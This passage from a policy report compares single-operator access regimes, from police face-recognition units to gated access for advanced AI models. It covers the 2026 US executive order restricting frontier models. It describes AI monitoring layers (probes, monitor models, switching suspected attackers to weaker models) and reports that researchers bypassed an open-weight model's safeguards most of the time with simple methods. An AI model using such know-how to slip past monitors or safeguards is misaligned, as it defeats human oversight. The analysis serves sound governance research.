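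H4640, the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), would close some of the gaps in Massachusetts. It would bar police from buying face recognition or asking any third party for results unless a law expressly allowed it, and it would make evidence from an unlawful search inadmissible. Defence lawyers would get the records of every face search in the investigation, including the other candidates the software returned. These rules would give people outside the police, the defence lawyers, a strong reason to look for unlawful searches. They would work less well against a detective who ran a secret search, found other evidence and never mentioned the search to the prosecutor.

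### Utah, Maine and the Netherlands

A central unit in Utah's Department of Public Safety ran face searches for other agencies for years before the state had a law on them. According to a paper published by the Utah State Legislature, the unit received 1,907 requests between October 2015 and November 2017. Federal agencies made 816 of them. The total monthly rate was roughly forty times that in the Massachusetts reports, although Utah has less than half as many people. Rudolph (2019), in *Statement of Harrison Rudolph*, told legislators that the unit had routinely searched more than five million licence and identity card photos without a warrant.

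According to KUER (2019), the department's commissioner told legislators that it ran a search only if the requesting agency supplied an active case number, but admitted that the system had weaknesses. Investigators also didn't tell the department whether its matches led to convictions. So a single channel didn't by itself keep the number of searches down or show whether they worked. It may have made searching easier, because federal agents needed to approach only one office to run a search covering nearly every adult in the state.

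The 2021 law made the department the only state body allowed to run searches on its photos. Police must explain in writing why the person in the image is probably connected to a felony, a violent crime or a threat to life. A probable match must pass at least three levels of review. The law also bans searches for civil immigration violations. But the department approves the requests itself, without a judge. FindLaw's *Utah Code of Criminal Procedure § 77-23e-106* requires it to report the types of crime, requests and probable matches to a legislative committee each year.

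Maine gave the job to a civilian agency. Since October 2021, its Bureau of Motor Vehicles has run searches within the state, while the State Police handle requests to the FBI and other states. Police need probable cause to believe that the person in the image committed a serious crime, unless they are trying to identify someone who is dead, missing or in danger. Both agencies keep anonymised logs that are largely public. Courts can't admit the results of unlawful searches, and people harmed by a breach can sue. Of the three American states, Maine comes closest to meeting Bovens's conditions for accountability, since outsiders can see the records, challenge a search and impose consequences.

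Dutch police compare images of suspects with a central gallery called CATCH. It holds photos of people arrested for or convicted of offences that carry at least four years in prison. The 2020 to 2023 figures come from Politie's *CATCH jaarcijfers 2021* and *CATCH jaarcijfers 2023*, and the 2024 figures come from Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*.

| Year | Images submitted | Usable images | Recognised | Recognised, as a share of usable images |
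| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1,046 | 843 | 112 | 13% |
| 2021 | 1,320 | 913 | 104 | 11% |
| 2022 | 1,098 | 631 | 130 | 21% |
| 2023 | 1,693 | 1,033 | 424 | 41% |
| 2024 | 2,022 | 884 | 499 | 56% |

The police started using a new algorithm at the end of 2023, and a central system gives every detective such an upgrade at once. The new algorithm can't explain the whole increase, since the share had already doubled in 2023. The unit also accepted only 44% of images in 2024, compared with 81% in 2020, and better images are easier to match. "Recognised" means that police experts judged the two faces to be the same, so the table can't show how often they were mistaken.

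The Dutch gallery also had a fault that affected every search, whichever detective requested it. Security Management's *Duizenden mensen onterecht in gezichtendatabase politie* found that the gallery included thousands of people who should not have been there, such as acquitted suspects. Police knew before they started using face recognition that it would probably include such people. Over nine years, about 71,000 people may have qualified for removal from the justice records, but officials handled only about 16,200 removal requests. The number of people in the gallery fell from about 1.6 million in December 2022 to 868,900 a year later.

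### What did the single channel add?

The warrant rule determines which searches are lawful and the reporting duty lets outsiders count them, but neither requires a single operator. Virginia requires the State Police and the chiefs of local and campus forces to publish their own figures by 1 April each year. Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports no searches, but it does not cover other forces. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) describes how officials had to analyse figures that forces had posted separately to get a statewide picture. A shared log would solve that problem and still let local forces run their own searches.

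In Massachusetts, the main gain was probably competence. One unit with a written policy took over searches from local forces that had run a handful and had no standards. A state could get much of the same gain by licensing only forces with trained examiners, but training several teams would hardly be worthwhile for about twenty searches a year.

Exclusivity also makes a breach easier to recognise, provided someone reviews the files. If only the State Police may search, a Clearview result in a local detective's file is immediately suspicious, whereas with ten licensed forces an auditor would first have to check who had permission to use what.

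The State Police also investigate crimes, so they are not a neutral operator. At least 17 of the 45 requests in the 2024 report came from their own troopers, more than from any other agency. Their records go to the department that oversees them, much as forensic results in England and Wales would stay within the planned National Police Service. H4640 would make the records public but would not appoint an independent auditor.

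A police agency can reasonably run the searches, since its examiners have the skills and the investigations are confidential. But it can't be accountable for them if only its own superiors check its work. The judge who approves a request is independent, but reviews it before the search and doesn't learn whether the match was wrong. The defendant has the most reason to find out, but Massachusetts law still doesn't require anyone to tell defendants about the search.

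## How would one operator for an advanced AI model work, and could others copy the capability?

An AI operator can watch its users far more closely than the State Police can watch detectives. Under structured access, every request and answer passes through the operator's computers, so the operator can record them all, refuse some and cut off a customer halfway through a job. It keeps this control only while nobody else has the model's weights or a model that is just as good.

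### Following a request

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would restrict a model with dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues warn that the field is young, and they take many of their ideas from banks, which have long had to check their customers. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples wants to scan its payment software.

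The operator first checks who is asking. The bank's staff show government identity documents, and the operator looks for their names on lists of known terrorists and in news reports. It can also read their past requests to see whether they have tried to bypass safeguards. Financial firms require riskier companies to list all their real owners, a check that might well have exposed the impostor with forged papers.

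Next, the bank states what it wants to do, much as biologists at many universities submit plans for risky experiments to a review body. The statement is mainly useful later, when the operator can compare it with the bank's behaviour. If the bank said it would test its own payment software and then asks about a power company's control systems, someone should find out why.

The operator then has to give the bank the dangerous function without giving it to everyone else. One way is to run the same model for all customers and check permissions whenever a request involves the dangerous capability. A cleverly worded request can often get past a model's trained refusals, but it doesn't change whether the user is an approved customer. Another way is to keep a second version of the model without the capability, and give only approved customers access to the full version through a separate, secured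 connection. This works only if developers can remove a capability, and researchers dispute whether current methods remove it or just hide it.

While the bank works, the operator logs and monitors its requests. Small programs called probes read the model's internal activity, a second language model scores the conversation for signs of harm, and people review the uncertain cases. Shah and colleagues recommend combining these methods because they tend to miss different things. They also suggest watching for the signs banks use to spot fraud, such as a sudden jump in activity or a new owner for an account. If something looks wrong, the operator can end the session, make the model refuse or switch the customer to a weaker model. Switching lets the operator study what an attacker tries next, provided the weaker model can't do much harm.

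Finally, the operator can withdraw access. It can suspend the bank's account, tighten the safeguards for everyone or retire the model. Any of these changes applies from the next request, but the operator can't take back answers it has already given.

An auditor also needs access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. It defines three levels of access. At the lowest, the evaluator can only type requests and read the answers, while at the highest, the evaluator can inspect the model's internals and gets comprehensive information about it. An auditor at the lowest level could send the operator fake applications, but would struggle to tell whether a version that is supposed to lack hacking skills really lacks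 them.

### Which steps suit several operators?

None of these steps requires an exclusive operator. Thousands of banks check identities under common rules, and any developer can build a permission check into its own service. But separate operators can't see what their customers do elsewhere unless they keep a shared log.

This problem already exists in DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order normally check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes research showing that a customer could defeat this check by dividing an order among several companies, and suggests logging or sharing information across companies.

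Access rules matter even more for specialised biological models than for chatbots. A chatbot can be trained to decline suspicious requests, but a model trained on DNA or protein sequences cannot infer its user's intent, so most of the safeguards have to sit outside it. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological tools. Of those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, so nobody controls who uses them.

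The proposals for tiered access in biology would mostly work with many operators. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions a model refuses, recommends that developers keep the most dangerous material out of the training data and withhold it from almost everyone. Verified scientists could access a second class of material under their institutions' supervision, and everything else would be open to everyone. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) applies a similar idea to training data. Researchers would work on the most hazardous data inside secure computing environments, which check credentials, monitor use and screen whatever leaves. The paper calls for governments to invest in a standard design for these environments, and several institutions could run them under the same rules.

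Someone still has to verify that the scientists are legitimate. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents software that screens a proposed genetic design, decides what the user's tier permits and signs a record of the decision. No tier unlocks a design that the screen refuses outright. The software includes a step for checking that a user is legitimate, but another organisation has to carry it out. *BioTIER* notes that neighbouring fields verify users by their institutions, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI biosecurity. A single national body could be useful here, because scientists would prove their identity once instead of to every company. That body would authorise users and wouldn't need to hold any model.

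Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, extend tiers to AI in general. Anyone could download the weakest models, which are for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, under controls that tighten as the models improve. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest, and nobody could download them. Each model gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its declared use and record of safety (S). The highest score decides its tier:

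T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

For example, a developer might offer a model for schools and score 1 for declared use. If the model can also act for hours without supervision and scores 3 for autonomy, it still goes in the top tier. This stops a developer from escaping the rules by calling a product educational. It also means one badly designed test could put a harmless model in the top tier, and Toh and Jain admit that the science of testing is immature.

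They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers and set the conditions of access. Developers could keep running their own models. A single body therefore makes most sense for setting the tiers, verifying users and keeping the log, while several companies can continue to hold the weights and run the model.

### Proposals for a single project

A few proposals do put the model itself in one place. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. It takes no position on whether the government should do so. The report announces four priorities for the project but sets out only three: keep measuring how hard it is to make such systems behave as intended,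 stay willing to abandon the race if they can't be made safe, and plan from the start for what happens after the project succeeds.

Hastings-Woodhouse then proposes seven safety features, beginning with rules for passing on bad news. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, each time they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a risk team separate from the people managing the risks. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, a US intelligence system that cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Staff who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous and have a representative argue their case.

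Three of the other features concern who can stop the project. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and developers would have to argue that a model was safe before moving to the next stage. A board of technical experts, empowered by Congress, could approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what existing ones may do. The internal auditors and the risk team would check how well the project handled its risks, and the risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

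The remaining features concern the longer term. A geopolitics division would track rival countries and prepare for emergencies, including theft of the model's weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to verify compliance with international limits on AI, perhaps using controls built into chips. The project would also need a plan for research done by AI systems, with board-approved limits on those systems' authority.

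These seven features are mainly about building a model safely. None covers giving hospitals or banks access to it, which is the operator's main job in this report's examples. The project would also need a way to stop private companies from building the same thing. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, might let the government take so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a comparable model. But lawyers disagree about whether the act goes that far.

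An international operator would face the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, ban such development everywhere else and share the benefits equitably. Companies could still build AI systems limited to particular tasks. The proposal does not address whether countries would agree to this or what rules would enforce the ban.

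| Design | Who holds the weights | Who authorises use | Who audits | How outsiders benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's US project | The government project | The board, for training new models and widening their permissions | Internal auditors and a separate risk team, besides the usual government oversight | The seven features don't cover this |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Presumably the member states, acting together | Presumably the member states | Members share the benefits, but other countries have no clear claim |
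| Toh and Jain's tiers | Each developer | Safety institutes set the conditions, and developers apply them | The safety institutes | Anyone can use weaker models, and vetted organisations can use the strongest |

People often call an international project of this kind a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The comparison works for shared funding but not for exclusive control. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. If an AI consortium published its model's weights, it would no longer be the only operator. The consortium could publish its safety research, but outside scientists would have to apply to use the model.

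A national project may also provoke other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would respond to one state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It is hard to know whether governments would go that far, but putting all advanced development in one project would make the target obvious. An international consortium would remove much of the motive for sabotage if the strongest powers joined.

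Getting countries to join may be the hardest part. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, but the Americans wanted working controls before they did so, and the plan failed. A country with the best AI models would face a similar choice about when to hand them over.

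### How far behind are the copies?

Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many further copies as they like. Physical goods such as Xyrem, or opium sold to a state buyer, can't be copied this way, and stealing them leaves the holder with less stock. Competitors can also match a model by training their own, or imitate it by training on its answers.

Open-weight models are matching closed ones quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. No stronger open-weight model appeared in the next month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. The best American open-weight model,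 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

General ability may not be a good guide to hacking skill, so direct tests are useful. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two kinds of test it ran: a set of 70 short tasks, and a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it did only as well as one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

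*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the model as good at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier. Z.ai released the stronger GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models using a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026.

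These estimates may all be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post comparing models on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

| Source | Ability tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General, best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
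| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The lag also held after April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability so far. In late September, an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial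 interest in restricted access, but tests by the American and British governments also show open-weight models catching up within months.

A developer can try to limit a dangerous capability by filtering the training data. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so one generation of general progress added far more hacking skill than the filtering removed. This fits Anthropic's view that a model's security skill comes largely from its general coding skill. Users can also train an open-weight model further, and Chan and colleagues cite studies in which researchers partly restored abilities that developers had tried to filter out of biological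 models.

### How do competitors catch up?

Some of the progress comes from distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

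If competitors catch up mainly by imitation, a single operator could lengthen the lag considerably, because it would have few customers and could watch them closely. Shah and colleagues add that a model's refusals may keep a competitor from copying its dangerous abilities in particular. But they also cite work showing that someone can gradually recover approximate information about a model's weights or design just by sending it requests. An operator would therefore have to limit how many requests even approved customers could make.

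If competitors mostly train their own models, restricting who can use a model won't hold them back for long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A company that can do this doesn't need another model's answers. Competitors probably gain the capability both through their own training and by learning from other models' answers, but public evidence can't yet show how much each contributes.

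Once a capability spreads, it also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $280 in six months and $77 in a year. Open-weight models are often already cheap. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

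### What could a mandate still control?

If a mandate covered only the operator's own model, the operator would have exclusive use of whatever the best open-weight models couldn't yet do. That advantage would last a few months for each new model. A sensible mandate would therefore stop covering a capability once anybody could download a model that had it. Otherwise, a hospital would still need permission to use a capability that criminals already had. The regulator could, for example, retest the best open-weight model every quarter to decide which capabilities to release.

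The government could instead forbid everyone else to use any model with the capability, including models that are already public. Criminals would ignore the ban, so it would bind mainly lawful users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* recounts that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in in 2026. Under a strict mandate, Hugging Face would have needed the operator's permission during the attack. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more.

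Z.ai made a similar argument when it released GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported. Z.ai had some doubts about immediate release, since it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. One critic quoted in The Next Web thinks defenders of open weights like Delangue overstate the benefits, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That seems right about hospitals, but it is an argument against publishing weights. It doesn't show that a hospital is safer if it can't use a model that has already been published.

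One country would struggle to stop publication alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open models either. A US ban would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available and only 93 days behind, so by Raschka's measure the ban wouldn't have lengthened the lag.

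A ban on publishing model weights would also have drawbacks. Anyone can run an open-weight model on private machines without sending data to its developer, and some safety research requires access to the weights. But AISI points out that publication is permanent. The developer can't monitor the copies, repair their safeguards or withdraw them, so a ban that came after a dangerous release would be too late to contain that model.

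Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips, prevent smuggling and perhaps build in features that reveal a chip's location. The United States has a strong position in AI hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there, compared with about 10% for China. Chinese companies still built GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so having fewer chips at most slowed them down.

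Controlling chips is also much more useful against people who train models than against people who run them. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but running one takes far less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI within a year. To enforce a mandate against every user, a government would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers, which few people would accept.

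### When is a short delay worth having?

A delay of a few months, which AISI calls "preparation time", can still help defenders if they use it well. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before malicious hackers had access to a similar model. GLM-5.3 can no longer exploit any of the flaws that those organisations repaired in time.

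The benefit of a delay depends heavily on how quickly fixes reach users. Suppose defenders with exclusive access find and fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, and each fix takes two months to reach users. If attackers get a similar model after three months, users will have fixes only for the flaws found in the first month, or 10% of the total. With a six-month lead, they will have fixes for about 34%. If fixes took one month to reach users, a three-month lead would be enough to cover 19%. So delivering updates faster may help almost as much as several more months of exclusive access.

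Slow updates can make the early search dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out flaws in the Firefox browser from fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A programme that finds thousands of flaws leads to thousands of such fixes, so developers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

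The operator also has to give defenders access quickly. Lyle Craker fought for twelve years to grow research cannabis and lost. An AI operator that took three months to approve a hospital would use up nearly all of a 93-day lead, so the hospital would get the model at about the same time as the ransomware gang. Large firms with lawyers would probably be approved sooner, although small hospitals may need the help more.

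Some dangers are also easier to prepare for than others. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the update to millions of machines. Shah and colleagues consider defence especially difficult in biology, and developing a vaccine or installing better ventilation takes much longer than a few months. A short delay would therefore achieve less against biological misuse, so it is more important to keep the dangerous weights from being published at all, but also less likely that a single national operator would be enough.

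Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, doubts that the danger is as urgent as Anthropic suggests. Blanco reports his observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. This is some evidence for his view, but a month is short, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. The early repairs might also partly explain the lack of attributed attacks.

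The benefit of a mandate is only the delay it adds to what companies would choose themselves. Anthropic chose to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. A mandate would have helped if another American company had been about to release an equally strong model to everyone, because the law could have stopped the release, but it would not have delayed Z.ai, a Chinese company.

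## What happened when access to the strongest US models was gated in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use its strongest model. By the end of June, US officials were approving customers for both Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had passed no new law giving them that job.

### From company lists to government approval

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. About 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. OpenAI ran a similar programme, called Daybreak, for its own security model.

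Anthropic explained its choice of partners in general terms. It said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet its security requirements. These criteria make sense when only a few organisations can have the model, but a single hospital would almost never meet them.

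President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of that expansion. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic announced two new models in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and Anthropic presented it as the safer of the two. Within days, the Commerce Department used its export powers to ban foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality.

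The government's reasons are only partly public. Officials were worried about the models' safeguards, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent it was concerned about safety at Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main backers, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the security industry thought the ban had a factual basis.

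On 26 June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number at roughly 20. OpenAI had agreed to the limit at the government's request but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies.

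| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more announced on 2 June | Anthropic |
| Mid-June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The Commerce Department banned foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew both models |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | The administration, with OpenAI's agreement |
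| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5 | About 100 organisations | The Commerce Department |

It is less clear when Fable 5 returned. In July, Quartz described it as still restricted, while The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the government had restored access to both models.

### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work.

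The first was a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. A model that crosses a set threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn why its model qualified.

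The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen their defences.

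Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before a developer gives a model to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March, and the public would get it some time after 31 March. The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

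Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Officials had earlier considered a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

The denial covers only section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers as they were. A Just Security article warning of a "Chokepoint State" argued that the administration couldn't lawfully impose licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That is probably right about the order, but the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead, and for about two weeks Anthropic's customers were affected as if the company had lost a licence.

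The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could decline to join a voluntary framework, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

### Does Gold Eagle decide who gets access?

Under a separate part of the order, section 2(d), the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

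The Gold Eagle clearinghouse's official task is to cut duplicate scanning for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real and decide which ones need fixing first. Without coordination, three banks that use the same payment program might each scan it, find the same flaw and report it separately to the maker. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse had already begun receiving reports from several industries. The statement gives Gold Eagle no role in deciding who may use a model.

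Three days later, CNBC reported a very different role for Gold Eagle, citing an unnamed source who described a central government body with authority over which partners get new models. Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval before adding anyone to a launch, which put the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. A White House official denied this, saying that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

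The order does not give the clearinghouse the power CNBC's source described. The framework in section 3 covers partner selection, so the source may have confused two parts of the order, or officials may have planned to combine them. Still, the denial is hard to accept in full, because three weeks earlier OpenAI had said publicly that the administration was approving its customers. Both statements could be true if OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's two best models offline.

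### What is known about the August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August they went through it with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting.

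According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The framework covers logging only while the government reviews a model. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who has access to it, and employees can make only limited use of it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, the limit is unusually strict, because companies often use a new model internally well before they sell it. But most of the misuse that a log should catch would happen later, when trusted partners have the model. No public account of the framework describes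 a log of what partners do, or one that Anthropic and OpenAI share. A customer who made suspicious requests to both companies could therefore escape notice at each.

The criteria for choosing partners are also unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that US companies are eager to join but don't know how the programme works. It isn't public whether foreign governments can qualify. By contrast, applicants could read Anthropic's own criteria for Glasswing, though these were brief.

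A refused applicant has no clear way to appeal. Executive Order 14409 provides no appeal, and under section 5(c) it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company hit by an export ban might still be able to sue under other laws. A bank left off the list would find that much harder, because it may never learn whether the government or the developer turned it down.

It is too early to judge whether the decisions were consistent. There is a reasonable explanation for why the government restored Mythos 5 while the less powerful Fable 5 was still offline, which critics found odd. About 100 vetted organisations were getting Mythos 5, whereas anyone could have used Fable 5. It is harder to see why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, or why Anthropic could serve about 100 organisations and OpenAI only 20. OpenAI had said that Sol was better at finding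 and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. Officials may have had good reasons for treating the two companies differently, but they haven't published any.

### Who did which job?

Anthropic and OpenAI each held their own models throughout, and approved customers gave the instructions. So there were at least two operators, and a customer refused by one could apply to the other. The government's influence grew only over authorising access. Anthropic authorised access alone in April, but in late June officials did so for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under section 3 of the order, companies and officials are supposed to authorise access together.

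The government appears to have been the one authoriser over several operators, but it didn't act through a single body. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of the review. Bessent, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading it together.

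OpenAI said that the administration approved its customers, while the White House said that such decisions were entirely up to the companies. If one of the 20 customers had turned out to be an impostor, each side could have cited its earlier statement to blame the other. Hamilton complained that New York's governor and council blamed each other in the same way. A mandate for a single accountable operator would at least have made either OpenAI or the White House responsible.

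Nobody clearly had the fourth job, auditing. Government testers examine what a model can do, not whether officials approved the right hospitals. Just before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. In Bovens's terms, the senators are a forum that can ask for an explanation, but as members of the minority party they have little power to impose consequences if they don't get one.

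### What did early access achieve?

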